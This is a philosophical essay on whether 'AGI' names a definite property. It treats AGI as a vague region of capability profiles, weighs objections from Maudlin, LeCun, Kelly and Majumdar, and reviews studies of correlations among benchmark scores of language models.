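A word is vague if it has borderline cases. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) defines these as cases where it is unclear whether the word applies, no matter how much one knows. Measuring a man of middling height to the nearest millimetre won't settle whether he is tall. But we can say that a man of 2.10 metres is tall without settling the borderline cases.

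The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, seems to threaten even the clear cases. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and the paradox assumes that removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't one. Applying that rule 9,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap. That is false, so the rule must fail somewhere, even though nobody can say where.

Philosophers disagree about why words like "heap" are vague. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which applies the debate to the design of AI systems, includes epistemicism and semantic indeterminacy among the rival accounts. Epistemicists think that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, but that no one can know the number. According to semantic indeterminacy, our use of the word has never fixed a number. Chen and colleagues' remark that any exact threshold is arbitrary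 fits the second account better. On both accounts, ten thousand grains can be a heap and one grain is not.

If nobody can name the day AGI arrived, that is no evidence that it hasn't. People make the same mistake as in the argument about sand if they reason that GPT-3 was not an AGI and each new model is only slightly better than the last, so no later model can be an AGI. The same reasoning, run backwards from a model that is an AGI, would imply that a pocket calculator is one too.

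The boundary of AGI is harder to draw than that of a heap of sand, because it depends on more than one dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that the paradox needs cases ordered along one dimension, such as the number of grains. A capability profile has many. A tester could start from a clear AGI and gradually reduce its memory, its reliability or its range of subjects, and each route would cross the edge of the region at a different point. Two people could agree on all of a system's scores and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because one cares more about memory. Similarly, people could agree that there are ten thousand grains of sand on a floor and still disagree about whether grains spread so thinly make a heap.

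### Eight tasks out of ten

A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage shows what such a region can look like. In December 2024, they listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI, will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI shortly before the bet, will give $20,000. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

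Ordinary adults might be expected to do four of the ten tasks, two need an expert, and four would stretch the most proficient people alive. There is one way to pass all ten, 10 ways to fail exactly one, and 45 ways to fail exactly two, so 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of results include at least eight passes.

Any two systems that qualify must have at least six successes in common, since they fail at most four tasks between them. A larger group may have none. Each of these five systems passes eight tasks:

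| System | The two tasks it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel |
| 2 | write engaging short biographies; learn almost any video game |
| 3 | write legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| 4 | write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay |
| 5 | make a Nobel-level discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

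No task is among the successes of all five systems, so they have only a family resemblance. All five pass the test, but it doesn't rank them, because none succeeds at everything another does and more.

Some of the 56 patterns will probably never occur, since a system that writes Oscar-level screenplays, for example, can presumably follow the plot of a film. But 34 of them include failing at least one of the tasks for ordinary adults, so a system could pass the test and still be very jagged.

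The threshold of eight tasks is exact, but the tasks are vague. Judges must decide whether a biography is "engaging", for example, and Marcus and Brundage give them broad discretion. The judges may allow some tailoring for each task, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They cannot credit one AI with the work of ten separate systems. They can also rule on how general the successful systems are, which the score alone doesn't show.

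The test would be far too hard as a definition of AGI. Only six of the tasks are at an ordinary or expert level, so a system must complete at least two of the four hardest to pass, and hardly anyone has both written a Pulitzer-level book and made a Nobel-level discovery. Chen and colleagues' objection to standards that exclude almost all humans would apply to such a definition. It doesn't apply to the bet, because passing is evidence of generality but failing doesn't prove a lack of it.

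### The lookup table

Several philosophers criticised the *Nature* article in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin attacked the article's starting definition. He argued that an enormous lookup table could, in principle, contain a suitable reply to everything a person might type. It could do any task that takes place through a keyboard, but no one would call it intelligent, so doing the tasks is not the same as being intelligent.

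Maudlin adds that how something came about is relevant evidence. A quick look is normally enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery store, but not if many people have spent a long time making convincing fakes. Similarly, good conversation is better evidence of intelligence in a human than in a machine that engineers built to produce it.

The usual reply is that the lookup table could not exist, because there are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 letters and spaces and only roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin answers that size doesn't affect a point about concepts, and that language models show an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. His second claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Size also matters as evidence, because a system too small to store all its answers must produce some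 of them another way. The lookup table is a poor comparison for such a system when it solves problems that nobody had solved before.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that language models are less mysterious than people. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. This standard is too strict, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells. Engineers also know much less about how a trained model solves a particular problem than about how they trained it.

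These objections concern whether a machine's abilities amount to real intelligence. Someone could accept Maudlin's point and still ask how broad those abilities are. An employer or a government would have good reason to care about the answer even if the machine were a lookup table.

### Human when convenient

An objection from Daniel Story bears more directly on the edges of the region. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and some of that involves moving a body. Yet when critics say that AGI needs a body, Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards humans, because people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent, but it would not have *general* intelligence as they had defined it.

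Chen and colleagues could answer that humans are an example, and an example doesn't set the limits of a category. A robin is a clear example of a bird, but other birds don't need a red breast. Chen and colleagues also require only the ability to do "almost all" human tasks, which leaves room for exceptions. Their own example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move but whose intelligence nobody doubted.

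This is a fair answer, but they still have to explain which human features are like the red breast and which are like having wings. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks they settle this too quickly. He thinks people who say that intelligence needs a body often mean that it needs to respond to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking did all his life.

### Whether humans are general

Chen and colleagues openly assume that humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nothing has it, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran questioned their assumption, and suspects that much of the discussion of AI confuses human intelligence with Alan Turing's idea of a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can. Universality makes sense for computers, but it doesn't follow that any mind has a similar property.

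Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* whether humans are truly general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that they are not general in any formal sense, and calls "human-level" a sociological comparison.

The doubt is justified if "general" means universal, but the region view needs only the weaker sense, ability over a wide range of tasks. Easwaran accepts that humans are more general than thermostats, calculators and probably most bacteria, but he denies that every pair can be compared. Some animals, governments, Wikipedia and some AI systems may be so different from us that neither side is more general. The region view allows for this, since two profiles can both be in the region without being ranked. But the doubt does make humans less useful as the example. If the human range is just one among several,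 a system could have a wide range without resembling us, and clear human cases would be little help in judging it.

### How much the region can admit

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, says that Chen and colleagues assume AI is similar enough to human intelligence to count, but give no criterion for how much difference is too much. If he is right, defenders of the region view can count any system they like as AGI.

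Clear cases set some limits on where the edges can be. Any profile that dominates one inside the region must also be inside, because getting better at something can't make a system less general. For the same reason, any profile dominated by one outside the region must also be outside. Suppose everyone agrees that an adult with scores of (50, 50) on two abilities is generally intelligent and that a narrow program with (95, 5) is not. Of the three example systems used earlier, B (60, 60) is inside because it dominates the adult. A (90, 20) and C (95, 30) remain undecided. C dominates the narrow program, but a profile can dominate one outside the region and still be outside itself.

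More clear cases would help. If everyone also agreed that a person with the profile (85, 15) was generally intelligent, A and C would both be inside the region. Such people may exist. In the Daily Nous comments, David Duffy compares the weaknesses of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. He doubts that a person with such a condition lacks general intelligence.

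The region therefore excludes some systems, such as a chess program, however well it plays. But clear cases help least in classifying jagged systems, which are the ones people argue about. Someone who wants to count a particular model as AGI can look for an unusual person whose abilities match the model's. A defender of the view can prevent this only by naming the clear cases before looking at the model's scores.

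Another way to limit the stretching is to say how general a system is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that replaces the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The top level covers the full range of human cognitive tasks in every domain, which no human could master.

### "AGI has arrived"

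The region view is supposed to help assess claims like those two executives made in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of "the AGI era" after the company released GPT-6 Astra, and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

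Brockman also suggested that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. A vague boundary makes that reasonable, since nobody expects to identify the exact moment when a child became an adult. But anyone making the claim still has to say which abilities a system needs and how good it must be at them, because otherwise no result could show that the claim was false.

The society tried to supply what was missing by comparing Astra against proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage tasks. This is close to the method Chen and colleagues recommend, in which evidence accumulates and no single test is decisive. For the imitation game, though, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

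Experts looking at the same generation of models disagreed by years about when AGI arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks it came with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, and he treats generality as separate from performance. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Chen and colleagues reject Bach's requirement, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one year.

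A vague edge can't explain a disagreement this large. People who share a concept of "tall" may argue about someone who is 1.80 metres tall, but not about someone who is 1.50. Agüera y Arcas requires breadth and very little depth, while Bach requires efficient learning, so they use one name for different regions. Aguilera Briones compares intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those of art and politics. People use these concepts to praise as well as describe, so rival groups keep disputing them even when they have more evidence. In 2023, for example, researchers who announced "sparks" of AGI in an early model largely agreed with their critics about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether it counted.

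In "Jagged AGI" (November 2026), Mollick defines AGI as covering only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and notes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. After testing Claude Fable 5.2, he concludes that it is "almost" AGI. He doubts that it could run a business independently and consistently, though he would also question a human who promised to make him money in exchange for twenty minutes of his time a month.

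The name "Jagged AGI" can mislead because it sounds like a kind of AGI, although Mollick now uses it more for systems that aren't AGI. He has also applied it to systems of very different ability, including the best models of April 2025, which were far weaker than current ones. Still, the name is more informative than "AGI has arrived" because it conveys that a system is broad, often expert, and unreliable in places that are hard to predict.

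Some decisions require a yes-or-no answer even when the concept involved is vague. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that in October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the answer, so the panel couldn't answer "borderline". The law similarly makes people adults at 18, although nobody matures overnight. A panel could choose a cut-off for AGI too, but it would be settling the terms of a contract, and a system just below the line might be barely distinguishable from one just above it.

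## The view that nothing answers to the name AGI

A panel that sets a cut-off for AGI could always have set a different one. Some people conclude that the cut-off marks no property and that "AGI" refers to nothing. Chen and colleagues set this view aside as too far from most discussion of AI, but uneven capability profiles are a serious argument for it.

A general word for ability is useful if it helps people predict things. Suppose most people's scores on two abilities are close together, such as (40, 40), (55, 55) or (70, 70). Anyone who hears that a new colleague averages 55 can guess both scores fairly well. But if three AI systems score (90, 20), (20, 90) and (55, 55), they all average 55, and knowing that doesn't help anyone guess either of a system's scores. A word like "clever" is useful for describing people because their abilities tend to go together. If AI abilities don't, the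 systems someone groups under the label "AGI" may have little else in common.

This argument is strongest against a single scale, and it also poses a problem for a region with vague edges. It is much weaker against the threshold view, because if a system scores at least 50 on every ability, people know something useful about each ability. Critics need other arguments to show that the term "AGI" refers to nothing.

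### Kevin Kelly's missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected the idea that minds can be ranked. He wrote that most technical people picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius near the loud end. He compared this to the old belief in a ladder of evolution, on which fish become reptiles, then mammals, then humans. Biologists have a better picture, a disk with the earliest life at its centre and every living species on its rim. Bacteria and cockroaches have as long a line of successful ancestors as humans do, so they are equally evolved.

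Kelly then considers eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. If intelligence had one dimension, it should be possible to rank them, but nobody has evidence for a correct ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which is far beyond any human, though squirrels are dim in other ways. Kelly thinks a mind is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

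The disk is weaker evidence than the animals, because species with equally long histories still differ in weight and running speed, and zoologists can rank them by either. Kelly also admits that the animals might share some general intelligence that nobody has measured. The lack of a measure is a reason to doubt that such intelligence exists, but it doesn't rule it out.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and so is plainly the better player. In the same way, a machine that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than they are, even if intelligence had a hundred dimensions.

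A reader of the post objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence. The choice of list matters, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Kelly's animal examples are therefore a good reason to doubt that every pair of minds can be ranked, but not to think that no pair can.

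Kelly separately argues that no machine will ever beat us at everything. Engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind built for many tasks would do them passably but none very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a system built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

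Such trade-offs limit systems that have the same resources. Suppose ability depends only on how much computing power a system devotes to it. A generalist that spreads 100 units over ten abilities gets 10 on each, while a specialist that puts all 100 into one ability gets 100 on it. But a generalist with 1,000 units gets 100 on all ten, which matches the specialist at its own task and beats the smaller generalist at every task. Trade-offs may explain why specialists are often the most efficient way to do a job, but they don't stop a large enough system from outdoing people at every task.

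### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the word "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". People use the term to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

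LeCun's favourite example is chess. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at it. On the podcast he explained that humans don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that people believe they are general because they can't see their own blind spots.

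Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is general in this sense, and he thinks human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

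Counting the possible rules for sorting simple pictures shows how small a share of them any brain could learn. A grid of nine squares, each black or white, can show 2⁹, or 512, pictures. A rule that sorts the pictures into two groups can put each one in either group, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules, a number with 155 digits. For a grid of 400 squares, just writing down a typical rule would take about 10¹²⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No brain or computer could learn most of these rules. If "general" required that, the word could never apply to anything, but Hassabis can fairly reply that nobody was using it that way.

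Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines would also make a home computer from the 1980s generally intelligent, since with unlimited time and memory it could run any program, including the best learning program anyone will ever write. Few people would say that it was. His better argument is that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. That wide range is general ability in the ordinary sense, and losing to a chess computer doesn't count against it, just as a decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still an all-rounder.

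The two men disagree more about the word "AGI" than about the future. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that most people would call such machines AGI, and treats his complaint as one about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that terminology matters when it sets a field's goal. Researchers who think humans are general may aim only to copy them, and neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This is a reasonable argument for a new name, but it doesn't show that "AGI" refers to nothing.

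The proposed replacement for AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. The proposed measure is how fast a system learns. But a system might learn a new language in an hour and take a year to learn to fold laundry. Learning speeds therefore also form a profile, and combining them into a single speed requires weighting them. The proposal also requires success at "any" human task, which is at least as demanding as the definitions it is meant to replace.

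### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. He told Manyika that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out a completely general intelligence. He takes them to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems, which concerns the search for good solutions. For example, a searcher can open two of three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and whichever two the searcher opens, they will find at least one coin in six of the eight. Looking in the first box before choosing the second makes no difference. Averaged over every possible arrangement, all strategies that never open the same box twice do equally well.

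A related result covers learning from examples. Suppose a learner sees three days of weather, each wet or dry, and must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. A learner who always predicts that the fourth day will match the third is right in eight of them, and so is one who always predicts a change.

Both results depend on giving every possibility equal weight, an assumption that *The Relativity of AGI* also states. Real weather patterns aren't all equally likely. In a town where 80% of days are like the day before, the first learner is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%. The theorem is still true, but its average includes all the towns where the weather behaves differently, and most of those are hypothetical.

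If all possible problems are weighted equally, nearly all of them are pure noise. LeCun remarks that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. The tasks a system can learn may therefore be a tiny share of all possible tasks and still include nearly everything people care about. If the theorem showed that nobody has general intelligence, it would also show that nobody is good at learning, because averaged over all possible problems, a scientist does no better than someone tossing a coin.

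The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on average over every possible problem, but not one that is broadly good in our world, where many different problems share the same patterns. For example, expecting things to stay much as they were helps predict the weather, traffic and the price of bread. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly avoids the theorem by giving simple environments more weight.

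Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who learns to read can use that skill for law, medicine and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete. Neither the theorem nor the energy argument can establish how much structure human tasks share.

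### Generality and the mix of tasks

Angshul Majumdar makes a more formal case in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "human-level" has no fixed point of comparison, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks for comparing them, and no standard allowance of time or other resources. This is true of the phrase on its own, but testers can specify what it leaves open. Burnell and colleagues, for example, state which adults to compare the AI with. Another tester might choose different people and get a different result, but both results would be definite.

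Majumdar then defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that describes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources. A system has to succeed at most tasks drawn from this distribution, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also meet four further conditions, including accurately judging how likely it is to succeed. He derives several theorems from this definition and takes them to show that no system is an AGI in any absolute sense.

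His theorem that generality is relative has a very short proof. He compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. By this reasoning, a chess program could be "general" in a world containing only chess. The theorem depends on accepting single-task worlds as legitimate tests of generality, and a definition that requires a wide mix of tasks would exclude them. Whether a system counts as general can still depend on which wide mix is used, but this matters most for systems with large weaknesses.

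Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can cost a system its AGI status, but only systems close to the threshold are that fragile. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on all of them. If a task it always fails is added as 1% of the mix, its success rate drops to 99% and it still qualifies. It would lose its status only if the new task made up more than 5% of the mix. Majumdar includes this condition in his theorem but leaves it out of his conclusion. A system that succeeds on 96% of tasks would fall below the threshold once the new task made up slightly over 1%.

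His result on robustness has a similar problem. The definition allows a system to get worse on some share of tasks when their details change, but the proof works only if that share is zero.

Another theorem limits the gap between a system's average score on practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. The expected gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of practice tasks and *I* measures how much the trained system depends on which ones it got. If *I* is 0.5 and there are 100 tasks, the expected gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small *I* makes practice results a more reliable guide to results on new tasks. Majumdar concludes the opposite, that when *I* is small, practice results can't reliably show how well a system will do on new tasks.

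One of Majumdar's theorems supports the opposing view. It proves that, for a fixed list of tasks, a system's average under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its weakest task, or its floor. A system with the profile (60, 60) averages 60 however often each ability comes up, so it passes a cut-off of 50 under every distribution. Whether a system passes a threshold on its floor therefore doesn't depend on the distribution, though it still depends on the list. Majumdar objects that adding a single very hard task to the list would make any system fail such a worst-case standard.

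Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can correctly determine which systems are AGIs. He relies on Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs' behaviour. The theorem applies to programs that might run forever, but his systems have limited time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could run a system on each task until its time ran out. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every system, so someone could still prove that a particular system is an AGI.

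After these corrections, the paper still supports a useful rule. People who call a system general should state which tasks they mean, how often each comes up, how they score them and what resources the system may use. But once they have, "AGI" does refer to something.

### A threshold without a sudden effect

Even a well-defined threshold might make no difference to the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will lead to sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and soon changed world politics. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread the same way, becoming useful at very different times in different industries.

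They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher but be unable to do the job because nobody will let it run large experiments on patients. A laboratory test of the AI therefore couldn't show at what level of capability it would begin to affect medicine.

Jaggedness might still cause sudden changes in individual jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks that one person has to do together, the employer needs that person until an AI has learned all ten. The change therefore comes when the AI's weakest relevant ability becomes good enough. But that ability differs between jobs, so the changes would tend to come at different times and blend into a gradual one across a whole economy.

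AI research may be an exception. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, with the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, the forecasters expect progress to speed up rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this but accept that it could happen and could bring some sudden effects. They add that definitions of AGI don't identify that point, since a system could be an AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being an AGI.

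If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, governments and companies shouldn't wait for an announcement of AGI before they act. But the term could still refer to something real. Reading is a real ability, even though the economy doesn't leap when one child learns to read. Kapoor and Narayanan even say that a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would arguably be an AGI, though they don't think it would matter much.

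### Every task at expert level

Defenders of the term can also define AGI so that jaggedness doesn't make the definition vague, for example as a system that does every human task at expert level. One system might master mathematics first and laundry last, and another might do the reverse, but both would eventually meet the definition. The tasks don't need to be weighted or ranked. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because human experts already do all these tasks. Even if each task required a specialist, a system that passed every request to the right specialist would qualify.

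Forecasters already use a target like this. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the median expert estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. That estimate is now too old to be much use as a forecast, but respondents could at least understand the question. Their understanding may not have been very firm, since Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same target in different ways can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

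People who think AGI refers to nothing can accept that this target is coherent. "A person over 150 years old" is also a coherent description, but no such person exists. Likewise, no human or current AI system is an expert at every task. Goldfeder and colleagues would add that testers could never finish checking, because the list of tasks keeps growing. Freezing the list on a certain date would solve that problem, but a bigger one is that the target provides no way to measure how close a system is to reaching it. One system might be hopeless at three tasks and expert at the rest, while another falls slightly short on thirty. Which is closer depends on how someone weights the gaps.

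The claim that nothing could ever count as AGI is therefore too strong. It is more plausible that "AGI", used without a list of tasks or a required level of performance, doesn't refer to any definite property of today's systems.

### Reporting the profile instead

On this view, people should publish a system's capability profile without a verdict on whether it is AGI. Each entry would give the tasks, the scoring rule, the resources and software the system used, and how people did on the same test. GPT-6 Astra's entry for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would list the human average next to its score, while its entry for AutomationBench would leave the human score blank. The profile could also include how long the system takes to learn particular new tasks, which would cover the ability Goldfeder and colleagues care about most.

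A profile of a system's capabilities contains scores that can't be recovered from the verdict "this is an AGI". Readers can weight the scores themselves, check whether the lowest one meets a cut-off, or decide whether the system falls within a chosen range of profiles. A hospital could look up how reliably the system reads scans and ignore how well it plays chess.

Profiles still require judgment, because an entry such as "memory" or "office work" is already an average over many smaller tasks that somebody chose. Even people who would drop the word "AGI" need AI abilities to be correlated to some extent if they want to use profiles to predict performance on untested tasks. If success at each task were unrelated to success at any other, a profile with a thousand entries would give no clue about the next task.

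## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Two abilities are correlated if systems that are better at one tend to be better at the other. If AI abilities are strongly correlated, people can rank most systems without arguing much about how heavily to count each ability, and someone who knows how well a model writes code can guess how well it will answer legal questions. Several groups have measured these correlations since 2023 and found that they are high. The causes are less certain, and high correlations among AI systems are poor evidence about how those systems compare with people.

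### From correlations to a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests, each scored out of 100:

| Model | Law | Coding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| X | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Z | 80 | 60 | 30 |

Models that do well in law tend to do well in coding, with some exceptions. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Here *r* is 0.6 between law and coding, and 0.8 between puzzles and each of the other two. The puzzle scores are lower than the rest, but this doesn't affect *r*, which depends only on how far each model's score is from the average for that test.

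To condense a table like this, principal component analysis first converts each score into standard deviations above or below the test's average. It then finds the weighted sum of these scores that preserves the most variation among the models. In this example, the best weights are 0.56 for law, 0.56 for coding and 0.61 for puzzles. The resulting sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 82% of the variance and ranks the models Y, Z, X, W. The other 18% includes details such as Z being better than Y at law.

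Factor analysis, a method similar to principal component analysis, assumes that a few unobserved abilities cause the correlations between test scores, and it separates out whatever is specific to one test. If one factor or component accounts for much of the variance and every test correlates positively with it, researchers usually call it a general factor.

The percentages of variance that the first component accounts for are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K* of the variance. With an *r* of 0.5, that is 60% for five tests but 54% for twelve. Even with five unrelated tests, it accounts for 20%.

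### One factor or several

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The models included versions of GPT-3 and dated from 2020 to the start of 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors were positively correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with only 29 language models.

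In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The average correlation and the share of variance are both higher than psychologists usually find in people.

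This is partly because the tests were narrow. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions, and none required spatial ability. Scores for law and ethics, for health, and for miscellaneous facts had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so the three were almost the same test. Some tests were also very long, which reduces the random error that lowers correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

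Gignac and another colleague had earlier proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to this pattern of positive correlations, whatever the level of the abilities. By that definition, a population of very weak models could have AGI, which is far from what most people mean by the term. Ilić and Gignac did not apply the term to their own result, partly because they had no spatial tests. They also thought the models might have *achievement*, or skill gained from training on similar material, instead of intelligence.

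Epoch AI found a similar pattern across a larger range of benchmarks. It ranked models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If coding and mathematics were largely separate skills, the second figure should be much lower than the first.

Even when two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.68, two models picked at random will rank in opposite orders on them about a quarter of the time, if scores follow bell curves. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, for example, swap places between mathematics and office work. Swaps will be more common between models of similar overall ability, which are the ones buyers usually have to choose between.

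Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in the cases where AI abilities do not rise together. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance in the scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

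More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. They suspected that the benchmarks were measuring much the same thing, so they gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology:

- In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver works out which item completes a three-by-three pattern.
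- In a spatial memory test, the solver searches for tokens hidden in boxes, without reopening boxes that cannot contain one.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver sorts cards by a hidden rule, which changes without warning.

A model's average on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but for the picture version of Raven's matrices the correlation was only 0.09. This suggests that the general factor would look weaker if the standard benchmarks included more tests of this kind. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result doesn't establish that visual reasoning is independent of other abilities.

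### Dates, size and training

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose four models from 2022 score (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10) and (20, 20) on two tests, and four from 2026 score 70 points higher on both. Within each year the two abilities are unrelated, but across all eight models the correlation is 0.98. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. Some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those models in a similar order.

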